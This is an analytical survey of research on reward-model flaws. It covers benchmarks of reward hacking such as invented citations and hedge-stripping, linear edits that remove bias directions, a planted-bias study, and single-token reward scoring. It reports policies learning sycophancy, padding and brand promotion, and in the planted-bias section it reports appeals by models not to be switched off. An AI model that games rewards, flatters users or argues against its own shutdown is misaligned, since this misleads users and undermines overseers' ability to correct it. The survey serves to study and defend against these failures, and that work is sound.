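Average accuracy ranged from 67.5 percent for Skywork 0.6B to 84.1 percent for Skywork 8B. Accuracy was only loosely related to model size. InternLM2 20B, the largest model, averaged 79.9 percent, less than a Skywork model with 3 billion parameters. Six of the eight models ranked every burden-inversion pair correctly, but none scored above 79 percent on pairs with missing elements. Perhaps an omission is harder to detect because it leaves no wrong sentence in the reply.

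Each legal pattern has only about 70 test pairs, so luck can move a result by 12 points in either direction. Of the ten results below 50 percent, only GRM on hedge stripping and Skywork 0.6B on made-up sources are clearly worse than guessing. A model that does no better than guessing still fails, since it should score the sound reply higher in nearly every pair.

The pairs are also less closely matched than they look. In the paper's example, a tenant facing eviction asks about defenses, procedural steps and what courts will consider. The hacked reply cites an invented case, *Garcia v. Evergreen Props.*, but it also drops most of the procedural advice, including the advice to respond to the court on time and attend hearings. A reward model could rank this pair correctly from the missing advice alone. Word counts are close on average (hacked replies have 1.01 times as many words), but replies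 with made-up sources ran 36 to 44 tokens longer in the training pairs, probably because case citations break into many tokens. Legalese padding leaves the legal substance intact, so in those pairs the sound reply is better only in style.

### Rewording a pair without changing which reply is better

RewardHackBench tests whether scores respond to a drop in quality. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests whether rankings stay the same when a text is altered without changing its quality. It applies 28 kinds of change to pairs of replies from RewardBench. Some add typos or quotation marks, some paraphrase the text or translate it into Spanish and back, and some rename the variables in a program. Not all of them preserve the meaning perfectly, but the better reply in each pair should still be the better one afterward.

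All ten leading reward models lost accuracy, and on some of the more adversarial changes they did worse than chance. The scalar model that had scored best on the original pairs lost first place on 18 of the 28 changes. One cause was a flaw in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, where the correct solution always puts the final answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95 percent to as low as 73 percent, so some of the original accuracy had come from the format.

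Stability is easy to achieve on its own, since a reward model that gave every reply the same score would be perfectly stable. It has to be reported together with accuracy, and the repair in this study shows why. The researchers trained a reward model on replies that people had scored directly, and added a penalty for scoring a paraphrase differently:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))².

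Here, s is the human score, y′ is a paraphrase of the reply y, and α, set to 10, is the weight given to consistency. On RewardBench's harder chat pairs, retraining reduced the average accuracy loss caused by the 28 changes from 16.6 to 8.7 points, but it also reduced accuracy on the original pairs from 70.6 to 66.4 percent. On the safety pairs, the retrained model lost less accuracy after the changes than the ordinarily trained model, but it was less accurate both before them (78.9 percent against 84.6) and after them (73.1 against 75.3), possibly because the training data contained no dedicated safety examples.

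The retrained model still gave better results than a standard reward model when the researchers used it to select replies, both in best-of-64 sampling and when they trained a policy on the selected replies. The resulting replies won up to 59 percent of comparisons with those from the standard model, with Llama-3-70B as the judge.

### Removing hacking directions from the reward head

HARVE, the repair that Liu and colleagues proposed alongside their benchmark, requires no retraining. It changes only the reward head, which computes the score as a dot product:

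r(x, y) = w · h(x, y).

The vector h is the model's internal representation of the prompt and reply, a list of 1,024 to 6,144 numbers in these models. The vector w holds the reward head's weights. HARVE edits w in four steps:

1. Pick the three or four legal patterns on which the model does worst in the training pairs. Keep only the pairs that fool it, meaning those in which the hacked reply scores higher.
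2. For each pattern, average the difference h_hacked − h_sound over those pairs and scale the result to length 1. This is the pattern's hacking direction.
3. Take the span of these directions, which is everything that adding and scaling them can produce. Compute the matrix P that projects any vector onto the span.
4. Replace w with w − αPw. With α = 1, this removes the part of w that lies in the span.

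Suppose w = (3, 4) and there is one hacking direction, (1, 0). A sound reply with h = (1, 2) scores 3·1 + 4·2 = 11, and a hacked reply with h = (4, 1) scores 3·4 + 4·1 = 16. Removing the part of w along the hacking direction, (3, 0), leaves (0, 4). The sound reply then scores 8 and the hacked reply scores 4.

Real pairs are less convenient. Let d be the average difference h_hacked − h_sound over the pairs that fooled the model on one pattern. This d lies inside the span, so after the edit the average score gap on those pairs is exactly

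(1 − α) · (w · d).

With α = 1, the hacked and sound replies score the same on average, and the sound replies score higher only if α is greater than 1. This probably explains why the strengths chosen for the eight models all exceeded 1, ranging from 1.10 to 2.50. At 2.50, the edited head penalizes the hacking directions 1.5 times as strongly as the original rewarded them. In the example, w would become (−4.5, 4), and the hacked reply's score would fall to −14, while the sound reply would score 3.5.

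These directions are based on very little data. Each pattern has about 20 training pairs, of which about nine fooled the model on average, and some directions are based on only three.

### What the edit costs

A hacking direction can also carry information about real quality. Suppose the first coordinate of h in the example rises with both padding and useful detail. A thorough, honest reply with h = (3, 2) originally scores 17, and a thin one with h = (1, 2) scores 11. With α = 1, both score 8, and with α = 1.25, the thin reply scores higher, at 7.25 against 5.75. In a legal setting, a direction estimated from invented citations may overlap with the one for genuine citations, and a direction for false certainty may overlap with the one for justified confidence.

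The paper's detailed results allow a partial check. The table shows how much each edit changed accuracy, in percentage points, on the patterns used to compute that edit, the other RewardHackBench patterns, and the hard part of RM-Bench, another public benchmark.

| Reward model | α | Targeted patterns | Other patterns | RM-Bench, hard part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 0.6B | 1.25 | +32.3 | +4.4 | +5.1 |
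| InternLM2 1.8B | 1.10 | +20.0 | +1.2 | −0.1 |
| GRM 3B | 1.25 | +36.4 | −0.4 | +3.6 |
| Skywork 3B | 1.25 | +17.3 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 2.50 | +22.4 | +4.2 | +20.7 |
| FsfairX 8B | 1.75 | +29.5 | +0.9 | +3.9 |
| Skywork 8B | 1.10 | +18.5 | −1.6 | +6.5 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1.60 | +15.2 | −1.9 | +1.1 |
| Average | | +24.0 | +1.0 | +5.3 |

(The paper's text gives average gains of 21.1 points on the targeted patterns and 2.4 on RM-Bench, and it reports improvement on the other patterns for all eight models. Its detailed results contradict all three statements.)

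The gains on targeted patterns are large, and for every model they exceed those from fine-tuning on the same training pairs mixed with general preference data. But that fine-tuning was light, with at most 942 pairs and a frozen reward head. Some RM-Bench scores also fell, which the averages don't show. Skywork 0.6B lost 7.0 points on code, GRM 3B lost 7.4 on mathematics, and InternLM2 1.8B lost 5.5 on safety prompts that deserve an answer.

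RM-Bench's hard part is also a poor test of what the edit makes worse. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, the benchmark has three versions of each reply: a short one, a detailed one in plain text and a detailed one with Markdown formatting. The better reply has the more elaborate style in the easy part, while the worse reply has it in the hard part. An edit that made a reward model penalize elaborate style would therefore raise its score on the hard part and lower it on the easy part, and Liu and colleagues report only the hard part. They also considered RM-Bench results when choosing α. Their hacking directions do overlap with style, with an average cosine similarity of 0.40 to a direction separating long, elaborate replies from short ones, where 0 would mean no overlap and 1 the same direction.

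### Biases that a linear edit can and cannot fix

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same edit to test which biases it works on. They removed a direction from h instead of w, which makes no difference to the score when the reward head is linear. Their pairs were more tightly controlled than those behind HARVE. To find a direction for length, for example, they took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, had a language model rewrite them at two to three times the length, and compared the average representations of the long and short versions. Both versions are correct, so the direction should contain little information about correctness.

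The edit could correct length bias, which often favored short replies over long ones. A reward model from the Allen Institute for AI scored a correct solution above a wrong one 81 percent of the time when the correct solution was short, but only 56 percent when it was long. Its developers had apparently overcorrected for the usual preference for long replies. The edit raised accuracy on long correct solutions to 76 percent and left accuracy on short ones almost unchanged. An older OpenAssistant model had the usual bias, with 50 percent accuracy when the correct solution was short and 84 percent when it was long. After the edit it scored about 46 percent on both, so its apparent skill had come from preferring longer solutions.

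Hedging gave a similar result. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered its win rate against a wrong answer by an average of 23 percentage points across five reward models. Hedge-stripping pairs expose the same weakness. The edit brought this penalty within 4 percentage points of zero for every model, but it also weakened a useful preference for direct correct answers. On mathematics questions that one Skywork model already ranked correctly, the direct correct answer beat its hedged version every time before the edit and only 60 percent of the time afterwards.

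The edit did little to reduce sycophancy. Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to the user's message. They counted agreement as harmful when the suggestion switched a reward model's preference from the right answer to the user's wrong one, and as useful when it switched the preference from a wrong answer to the user's right one. Averaged over five models and four datasets, removing the agreement direction lowered harmful agreement only from 44 to 38 percent, while useful agreement fell from 51 to 27 percent. On the mathematics questions, the Allen Institute model's harmful agreement rose from 76 to 89 percent.

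To explain the difference, the researchers trained linear classifiers on the models' representations. The classifiers separated long from short solutions almost perfectly in four of the five models, and removing a single direction usually reduced their accuracy to near chance. In all five models, they were much worse at separating harmful agreement from useful agreement. If both kinds of agreement share a direction, removing it would remove the useful kind along with the harmful kind.

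This comparison is somewhat unfair, however, because the sycophancy test was harder. To separate the two kinds of agreement, a classifier has to tell whether the user is right, whereas the length test only required it to tell long replies from short ones. Telling justified length from padding is much harder, and a test of that might have made length look just as intractable. The results do show that an edit works well when the reward model should ignore a feature altogether, and badly when the feature deserves reward in some replies and a penalty in others.

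The second bias the researchers class as resistant is a bias toward the writing style of particular language models. They measured how much more probable a reply was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the reply's reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.37 for one pairing. However, the researchers pooled rewards across prompts, so the per-prompt constants add noise. The correlations could also reflect quality rather than style, since a language model may assign higher probability to good replies.

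Removing the fixable biases had little effect on accuracy. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent after the length edit and stayed at 70.1 after the hedging edit. However, the researchers' test for ruling out serious damage allowed a loss of up to 5 points, which is as large as the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard. Removing the directions for an answer's position in a list left one 8-billion-parameter Skywork model's accuracy almost unchanged, at 85.3 percent, but shrank its average score gap between good and bad replies from 10.7 to 6.9 points. With an unchanged KL penalty, reinforcement learning would push about a third less strongly toward good replies.

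The length edit raised average accuracy from 62.1 to 62.8 percent in best-of-64 selection on held-out mathematics questions. Almost all of the gain came from the old OpenAssistant model; accuracy with each of the other four changed by 0.2 points or less.

### Finding unlisted biases and choosing which edits to apply

These tests all begin with a list of known faults, and some biases escape paired tests until selection amplifies them. In *REWARDEXPLAINER*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose new candidate faults. The model is given two replies and told which one the reward model scored higher, and it describes a behavior that might explain the difference. A second language model then adds that behavior to the lower-scoring reply and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes only if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. The researchers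 trained the explainer further on preference pairs of passed and failed explanations. For one reward model, the explainer's pass rate reached 48 percent, compared with 36 percent for GPT-4o.

From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral, the method produced six candidate hacks:

- padding with redundant explanation
- polished, expert-sounding language
- repeating the user's own details back
- broadening the topic beyond the question
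- more decisive wording
- precise but unsupported statements of uncertainty

Some of these behaviors are faults only in certain replies. A numerical confidence range, for example, is useful if it is accurate. A passed test therefore shows that the behavior changes the score, but a person still has to decide whether it should.

To repair the reward model, He and colleagues inserted the hacks into rejected replies and fine-tuned the model to keep scoring the preferred replies higher. Adversarial training similarly uses overrated replies that a policy has found. RM-Mistral's accuracy on RewardHackBench rose from 70.2 to 78.7 percent. But fine-tuning on an equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2 percent, so the discovered hacks account for only about 2.5 points of the 8.5-point gain. The advantage over ordinary data was 3.1 points for FsfairX and 0.4 for a Skywork model.

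*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also edits the reward head, but it chooses the edits separately for each new dataset. The researchers prepared edits for seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. For each attribute, they trained a detector on the reward model's representations and found the direction in h that varies with the detector's output. They then made each edit as strong as possible without losing more than a fixed amount of accuracy on held-out preference pairs.

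Given a new set of replies, BiasReducer ranks the attributes once by how strongly the original reward varies with each attribute and once by how much each edit would change the scores. It adds the two ranks and applies the edits with the lowest totals, up to four at once. It needs no preference labels for the new data. On one benchmark, its selection included the best available edit 86 percent of the time.

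Without labels, however, the method can't distinguish a bias from a justified preference. If users really want detailed answers, reward will vary strongly with length, and the length edit will still rank high. The benchmarks can hide this problem. In one of them, average accuracy rose from 32.8 to 50.8 percent, but people preferred the shorter reply in all 1,000 pairs, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether weakening the reward for length lowers accuracy when people prefer the longer reply.

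The more useful evidence comes from training policies on an edited reward model, which the HARVE study did not attempt. Liu, Miao and colleagues trained two small language models by reinforcement learning with the original and edited versions of RM-Mistral, and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the results:

| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 0.06 | 274 |
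| | Original | 4.29 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 0.03 | 291 |

The original reward model made both policies wordier and more sycophantic. The edited one prevented most or all of this without lowering judged quality. The lower sycophancy score could still be consistent with the finding that a linear edit can't isolate sycophancy, because the score would also fall if the policies had become less willing to agree with users who were right. The main results do not measure that separately.

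## A bias that paired tests missed and selection amplified

A matched pair isolates one feature, but the replies a policy writes in training differ in many ways at once. A feature that lowers the reward can therefore still spread if it usually appears with something that raises the reward by more. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built such a case on purpose in *Alignment Tampering*.

Developers usually collect preference pairs from the model they are about to train, and annotators give no reasons for their choices. If the model's better replies also tend to praise a certain brand, most of the winning replies will praise it. The reward model then has no way to learn from the pairs that annotators didn't care about the brand. The paper calls this alignment tampering, although the model need not intend it.

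### Planting the bias

The main planted bias was a harmless overuse of the word "AI". GPT-4.1-mini wrote two kinds of reply to prompts from Anthropic's public preference data. One kind was accurate and safe and kept mentioning "AI". The other told the user to do something harmful, without a warning, and left the word out. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write both kinds about equally often when a prompt contained "can you". The fine-tuned model used "AI" in 42.4 percent of replies to those prompts and 11.8 percent of replies to others.

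The rest was an ordinary training process. The model wrote four replies to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the top and bottom replies became a preference pair. Only the chosen reply contained the keyword in 41.2 percent of pairs, and only the rejected reply contained it in 0.1 percent. The figures were similar when twenty crowdworkers judged replies to about 1,000 prompts, at 36.1 and 1.3 percent. GPT-4.1 preferred the version without the keyword in 79.4 percent of pairs with nearly the same content, so it was not favoring the word itself.

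Before training, 19.4 percent of the policy's replies contained the keyword. Reinforcement learning with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) against a reward model trained on these pairs raised that to 100 percent, as did training the policy directly on the pairs. Best-of-n raised it to 60 percent at n = 16. The replies' judged quality rose too. Nine less innocuous biases also grew under best-of-n, including sexism, promotion of Tesla and appeals by the model not to be switched off.

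### Opposite answers from two tests

For the paired test, GPT-4.1-mini wrote two replies to each of 1,000 new prompts, with the same content except that one included the keyword "AI". The researchers scored these pairs with their own reward model and with three designs meant to resist reward hacking (InfoRM, WARM and RRM), all trained on the affected data. They also used four public reward models that were not trained on those data. The table compares the results with the scores that the same reward models gave to the policy's own replies. Each gap is the average score with the keyword minus the average without it.

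| Reward model | Keyword reply scored higher (% of pairs) | Gap in matched pairs | Gap among the policy's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trained on the affected data* | | | |
| Standard | 76.9 | +0.61 | +8.48 |
| InfoRM | 87.0 | +0.60 | +5.24 |
| WARM | 96.8 | +0.64 | +4.74 |
| RRM | 62.6 | +0.27 | +5.08 |
| *External* | | | |
| Skywork | 24.2 | −4.52 | +31.1 |
| SARM | 13.8 | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| URM | 12.9 | −1.57 | +6.54 |
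| QRM | 30.3 | −0.36 | +1.02 |

Each reward model has its own scale, so only the signs and the ratios within a row are comparable. All four external models pass the paired test but give the policy's keyword replies the higher average score. When the researchers used these models for best-of-n, the share of replies with the keyword rose as n grew.

The last column averages scores across prompts, so some of the gap may come from differences between the prompts. About a fifth of the prompts in Anthropic's data contain "can you", and at the rates above they would supply nearly half of the keyword replies. The best-of-n result doesn't have this problem because it only compares replies to the same prompt.

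Invented numbers show how both tests can be right. Suppose the keyword costs a reply 0.5 points and good content is worth 2:

| | With the keyword | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Good content | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Poor content | −0.5 | 0.0 |

A matched pair compares two cells in the same row and gives a gap of −0.5. But this policy writes only good replies with the keyword and poor replies without it, so among its own replies the gap is 1.5 − 0 = +1.5. If 20 percent of its replies have the keyword, 97 percent of batches of 16 will contain at least one, and best-of-16 will return a keyword reply from each of those batches. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, the ideal policy would use the keyword in 53 percent of replies. A tester who used the matched gap of −0.5 would have predicted a fall to 13 percent.

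### Why the sturdier reward models didn't help

The three robust designs fail the paired test for understandable reasons. InfoRM removes information that doesn't help predict preferences from its internal representation, but the keyword does help predict them in these data. WARM averages the weights of several reward models that all learned from the same pairs, which probably removes their individual errors but keeps the one they share. RRM adds pairs in which the rejected reply was a chosen reply to another prompt, so that features unrelated to the prompt also appear in rejected replies. This greatly reduced the imbalance, but the keyword still appeared only in the chosen reply in 10.3 percent of the augmented pairs and only in the rejected reply in 4.1 percent.

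In reinforcement learning, the keyword rate reached 100 percent with WARM. It stayed at or below 59 percent with InfoRM and 67 percent with RRM, but those policies also improved much less. They beat the starting policy in 64 and 70 percent of comparisons, respectively, while the WARM policy did so in more than 90 percent. The result looks much like that of stopping the run early. Under best-of-n, the keyword spread at nearly the same rate with all three.

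The table suggests why. If the effects are additive, the keyword accounts for 5 to 14 percent of each affected model's gap among the policy's replies (0.61 of 8.48 points for the standard model). Nearly all the rest would come from the quality of the replies, apart from any effect of the mix of prompts. A reward model that neither rewarded nor penalized the keyword would have selected much the same replies.

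Collecting more pairs from the same policy wouldn't help either. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) explain that reliance on an irrelevant feature comes from the distribution of the training pairs, so it persists even with unlimited data. They propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good replies that differ only in that feature, with each version marked as the winner half the time. The loss on a tie is lowest when both versions score the same, so ties should repair a reward model that has learned to favor the keyword. In the invented example, though, they would move the matched gap from −0.5 to 0 and so widen the gap among the policy's replies from 1.5 to 2.

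Hahm and colleagues also repeated the whole process, adding preference pairs from the newly trained policy each time. By the fifth round the keyword spread much more slowly, because both replies now contained it in 65 percent of the pairs, so those pairs provided no evidence of a preference for or against it. Quality also rose more slowly.

### Is the reward model just rewarding quality?

One could object that nothing has gone wrong here, because the replies without the keyword told people to do harmful things. A good reward model would not prefer them just to avoid a superfluous "AI".

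I think we have to concede this for the four external models, at least on this evidence, which covers only the keyword and not the propaganda or the brands.

A control experiment supports it. When the researchers trained policies whose keyword replies were only slightly better than the others, best-of-16 selection raised the keyword rate from 11.0 to 33.2 percent. When the two kinds of reply were about equally good, the rate didn't rise.

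The objection fails for the reward models trained on the affected data, which score replies with the keyword higher even when the content is the same. This bias is small next to the effect of quality, but it determines which kind of reply becomes more common once the policy can write good replies both with and without the keyword. Suppose β = 0.1 and a good reply without the keyword starts out a twentieth as common as a good reply with it. A reward model that subtracts 0.5 points for the keyword multiplies the rarer reply's odds by e^5, or about 148, making it 7 times as common as the other. A reward model that adds 0.6 points for the keyword divides those odds by about 400. An unbiased reward model can therefore undo the habit if the policy ever produces the better reply, while a biased one reinforces it.

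To isolate this effect, Hahm and colleagues started with two small models trained on ordinary chat data, in which the keyword wasn't associated with quality. Reinforcement learning against reward models trained on the affected pairs raised the keyword rate from 10.0 to 21.4 percent in one model and from 11.0 to 15.0 percent in the other. They did no matching run with an unbiased reward model, and the second rise is small enough that chance might explain it.

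Even when the reward model is accurate, the developer still ends up with a chatbot that promotes Tesla. A 0.5-point penalty for the promotion amounts to a prediction that 62 percent of people will prefer the version without it. If that prediction is right, the penalty is accurate, but it can't outweigh a 2-point difference in quality. The developer can fix this by adding good replies without the promotion to the pool.

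### Two neutral baselines

The choice of neutral text determines what the test measures. Comparing a reply with a copy that has the feature edited out shows how the feature affects the reward model's score, while comparing it with the policy's other replies to the same prompt shows what selection will favor.

A model asked to change one feature of a reply may change others too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to change only whether a typo-filled film review began with a vowel. GPT-4o also fixed the typos, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite would wrongly attribute the 2-point rise to the first letter. They therefore have the model rewrite the rewrite to reverse the requested change, then compare the two rewrites, which both scored −5.6 here. They consider the plain difference in average scores flawed because it mixes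 the effect of the feature with the effects of whatever accompanies it. They are right if the goal is to understand a reward model, but selection acts on that mixture, and they acknowledge that it isn't clear how the isolated effect carries over to a trained policy.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what does carry over. Let p be the share of the starting policy's replies to a prompt that have some feature. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) among those replies, m₀ the average among the others, and Z the average over all of them. Under the ideal policy, the share changes by

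p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

With the invented scores and β = 1, this gives the rise from 20 to 53 percent. When optimization is weak, whether the feature becomes more or less common depends only on which group has the higher average score. Under stronger optimization, a few extreme scores can reverse the direction. Suppose every reply without the feature scores 1, while 99 percent of those with it score 0 and the rest score 10. The average gap is −0.9, and the feature becomes rarer at β = 10 but becomes dominant at β = 1.

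They tested the average gap on sycophancy. For each prompt, they compared 64 replies that agreed with a user's mistake with 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-n made a policy more sycophantic as n grew, and on the rest it made the policy less sycophantic. A tester can also skip the averages, run best-of-n on the starting policy and count how often the feature appears as n increases.

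*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a comparison of this kind on a real product. OpenAI's models had begun to put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors, and did so more with each release. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5 percent of its replies but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions. Engineers took replies written during reinforcement learning and compared those that mentioned the creatures with replies to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the nerdy style gave higher scores to the creature replies in 76.2 percent of the datasets they audited. Matched pairs would be needed to tell whether the reward favored the creature words or the playful writing around them. The comparison still identified the source, and OpenAI removed that reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data. By then the habit had spread to replies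 without the Nerdy setting, and GPT-5.5 was already in training.

People noticed the goblins because the word is odd. Both baselines require a tester who already suspects a particular feature. Hahm and colleagues tried to remove that requirement by sampling 512 replies to each of 200 prompts and checking whether the replies fell into separate clusters with different rewards. The method flagged 50 prompts for the model with the planted bias and 2 for an ordinary model, and "can you" was the most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts. But more than half of the flagged prompts didn't contain the trigger, and the method missed 44 percent of the prompts that did. A subtler bias, with a smaller gap between good and bad replies, would presumably be harder to find this way.

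## Scoring every single-token reply

Testers who don't know which feature to suspect could in principle score every possible reply. There are far too many replies of ordinary length, but scoring every single-token reply is manageable. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words, word fragments and symbols from a fixed vocabulary. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the complete reply to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

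Nine of the ten models were in the top twenty of the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters. Four are based on Gemma 2, a Google language model with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and six on Meta's Llama 3 family, with about 128,000. These vocabularies include foreign words, emoji, pieces of computer code, runs of spaces and control tokens, such as the one that marks the end of a text. Scoring every token with all ten models takes fewer than two million evaluations. Each model's scores can be meaningfully ranked because every reply answers the same prompt.

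### The top and bottom of the list

Two of the models come from the same developer, and their rankings look quite different:

| | Gemma-based, 2 billion parameters | Llama-based, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest | LOVE (4.56), felicity (4.47), sonder (4.22), Wonder (4.19), HOPE (4.16) | freedom (3.36), LOVE (3.25), LIFE (3.20), CONNECTION (2.97), imagination (2.84) |
| Among the lowest | Words for rape and murder, "Hitler", several slurs (−9.3 to −9.6) | .assertFalse (−11.43), "homosexuals" (−11.31), "jihadists" (−11.06), .startswith (−11.00) |

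The writer John Koenig coined the word "sonder" in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The Llama-based model's lowest-scoring tokens are mostly fragments of code.

The bottom of the list matters less for reinforcement learning than the top, because training can discourage only what the policy writes, and a policy will almost never answer this question with ".assertFalse". Nonsense tokens with high scores are the greater concern, and the paper's appendix contains some that its main text does not discuss. In a Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters, again from the same developer, the second-highest-scoring token was the control token that marks the end of a text, which amounts to an empty reply. The code fragment ".Nullable" ranked above "happiness", and "InterruptedException", the name of a programming error, was also in the top twenty. This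 reward model scores 91.5 percent on RewardBench, according to a model card on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

A policy might never exploit these errors, because it would first have to try an answer such as ".Nullable". It is more likely to try the empty reply, because it ends every reply with a token of that kind and might sometimes produce one early.

### Skew, scale and disagreement

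In both models from the table, the best tokens score six or seven standard deviations above the average for tokens that the two vocabularies share, and the worst score about three below it. All ten models have a longer tail of high scores than of low ones, although the skewness was only 0.07 for one 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, against 0.44 to 1.76 for the others. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may suit reinforcement learning, which depends mostly on distinctions among high scores. The skew could also arise simply because few tokens are decent answers to the question, so any competent judge would give a few high scores and many low ones. That also makes the average token a poor neutral baseline, since almost any sensible English word looks unusually good by comparison.

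The models' scales differ greatly. The standard deviation of scores across tokens was about 3.5 points for one 27-billion-parameter Skywork model and below 0.04 for ArmoRM. A fixed threshold for an "unexpectedly high" score therefore would not work across models. A developer who replaced the Skywork model with ArmoRM and kept the same KL penalty would also weaken the optimization roughly a hundredfold.

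The rankings correlated positively for every pair of models, but often weakly. The researchers used size, developer, base model and position on RewardBench to predict how well two models would agree. Closeness on RewardBench was by far the best predictor, and together with the base model it explained 80 percent of the variance. That regression deserves little weight because ten models make only 45 pairs, the pairs overlap, and leaderboard position is correlated with the base model. The three large Gemma-based models ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th, and all six Llama-based models ranked between 10th and 20th.

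### Asking for the worst thing

Changing "greatest" to "best" hardly altered the rankings. Changing it to "worst" altered them but did not reverse them. Code fragments scored low on both the "greatest" and "worst" questions. Evasive answers such as "depends" and "impossible" scored high on both, as did "sonder". For the 8-billion-parameter model with the odd top-ranked tokens, "Belgium" and "Denise" were among those with the highest combined scores.

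The researchers also matched tokens to word lists that rate how positive or negative each word is. For the "greatest" prompt, scores rose with positivity more steeply among positive words than among negative ones in eight of the ten models. For the "worst" prompt, the slope was steeper among negative words, but in only five models. Christian and colleagues compare this to how people focus on an option's merits when they choose and on its faults when they reject. They worry that asking annotators only for the better reply leaves reward models insensitive to differences among bad replies, where harmlessness matters most.

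Their experiment can't test that worry because changing the question put to the reward model also changes which words are good answers. "Despair" is a sensible reply to one prompt and a silly one to the other. A model that distinguished more finely among good answers than among bad ones would produce both results, whatever question its annotators had faced. Testing whether the annotators' question matters would require collecting preferences under both wordings and training a reward model on each set.

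### A bonus for common words

More frequent English words tended to get higher scores. The relationship was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are also more common than negative ones, so the researchers repeated the analysis with sentiment held constant. The effect then remained in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". Since "best" and "greatest" produce almost the same rankings, the gap between two models and five suggests the result is fragile. The evidence is better for "worst", where the adjustment strengthened the effect, but even there, familiar words may score higher because they are better answers than obscure ones.

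If the bonus is real, reinforcement learning would compound it. Suppose the reference model already writes each word in proportion to its frequency f, and the reward model adds b · log f to the score. The ideal policy multiplies f by e^(b · log f / β), which gives

π ∝ f^(1 + b/β).

With β = 0.1 and an invented b of 0.05, a word ten times as common as another becomes about 32 times as likely. Christian and colleagues suggest this kind of effect could help make chatbot prose bland.

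### Comparison with 1.8 million human choices

These rankings alone don't show what people would have preferred, so the researchers used data from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two things with Wikipedia entries and asks which they rank higher. The site had collected 1,805,124 choices by 12,515 users among 7,530 items, including "Sliced bread" and "Freedom of the press". The reward models scored each of these items as a reply to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

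Kendall's τ, the measure of agreement, is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. It averaged 0.29 between models and people and 0.55 between pairs of models, which means that, ignoring ties, a reward model and the human ranking put two random items in the same order about 64 percent of the time, and two reward models did so about 77 percent of the time. We can't easily tell how bad 64 percent is without knowing how well one half of the website's users would predict the other half's ranking. The users also saw pictures, chose to take part and answered a vaguer question than the models did.

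Some of the differences are too large to explain this way. People ranked "Universe" first, but its average rank among the models was 320th. "Electronics" fell from 78th to 3,966th, and "Human sexual activity" from 45th to 5,913th. Five of the models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but the 8-billion-parameter model that gave ".Nullable" a high score ranked "Sports bra" first, and ArmoRM ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first.

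The models' ordering matched people's slightly better among the 100 items people ranked highest (τ of 0.19) than among the 100 they ranked lowest (0.08). The researchers take this as further evidence that the models are insensitive to bad answers. With only 100 items in each group, τ typically varies by about 0.07 by chance, so the difference could easily be luck.

### Low scores for the names of groups

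In the human ranking, "Black people" was around 203rd of 7,530, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. The one-word search had produced similar results. The Llama-based model in the table scored "homosexuals" 0.63 points below a word for rape. Taken literally, that gap is a prediction that 65 percent of people would choose the word for rape over "homosexuals" as the greatest thing ever. Surely no annotator ever compared the two, so the model must have extrapolated the order from other data.

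Christian and colleagues suspect that harmlessness training causes the low scores for words naming minorities. These words appear often in the unsafe or rejected replies of preference datasets and rarely in neutral ones, so a reward model could learn to penalize them along with the abuse. Hate-speech detectors have made the same mistake, flagging harmless sentences because they contained "Muslim". The researchers also attribute the difference between their two models to training. Words about violence among one model's lowest-scoring replies suggest that it was trained for harmlessness, while code fragments among the other's suggest training for helpfulness.

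Some evidence supports this. When the researchers ranked tokens by the probability that the underlying Gemma language models give them as answers to the "best" and "worst" prompts, taboo words were not concentrated at the bottom. This suggests that reward training is the source, although junk tokens fill the bottom of those lists and may hide a weaker effect. The training data are also consistent with this explanation. According to the models' Hugging Face cards, the first-stage version of the Gemma-based model was trained on a mixture with "safe_pku" in its name, apparently a safety dataset, while the first stage of the Llama-based model used a different mixture, preference_700K.

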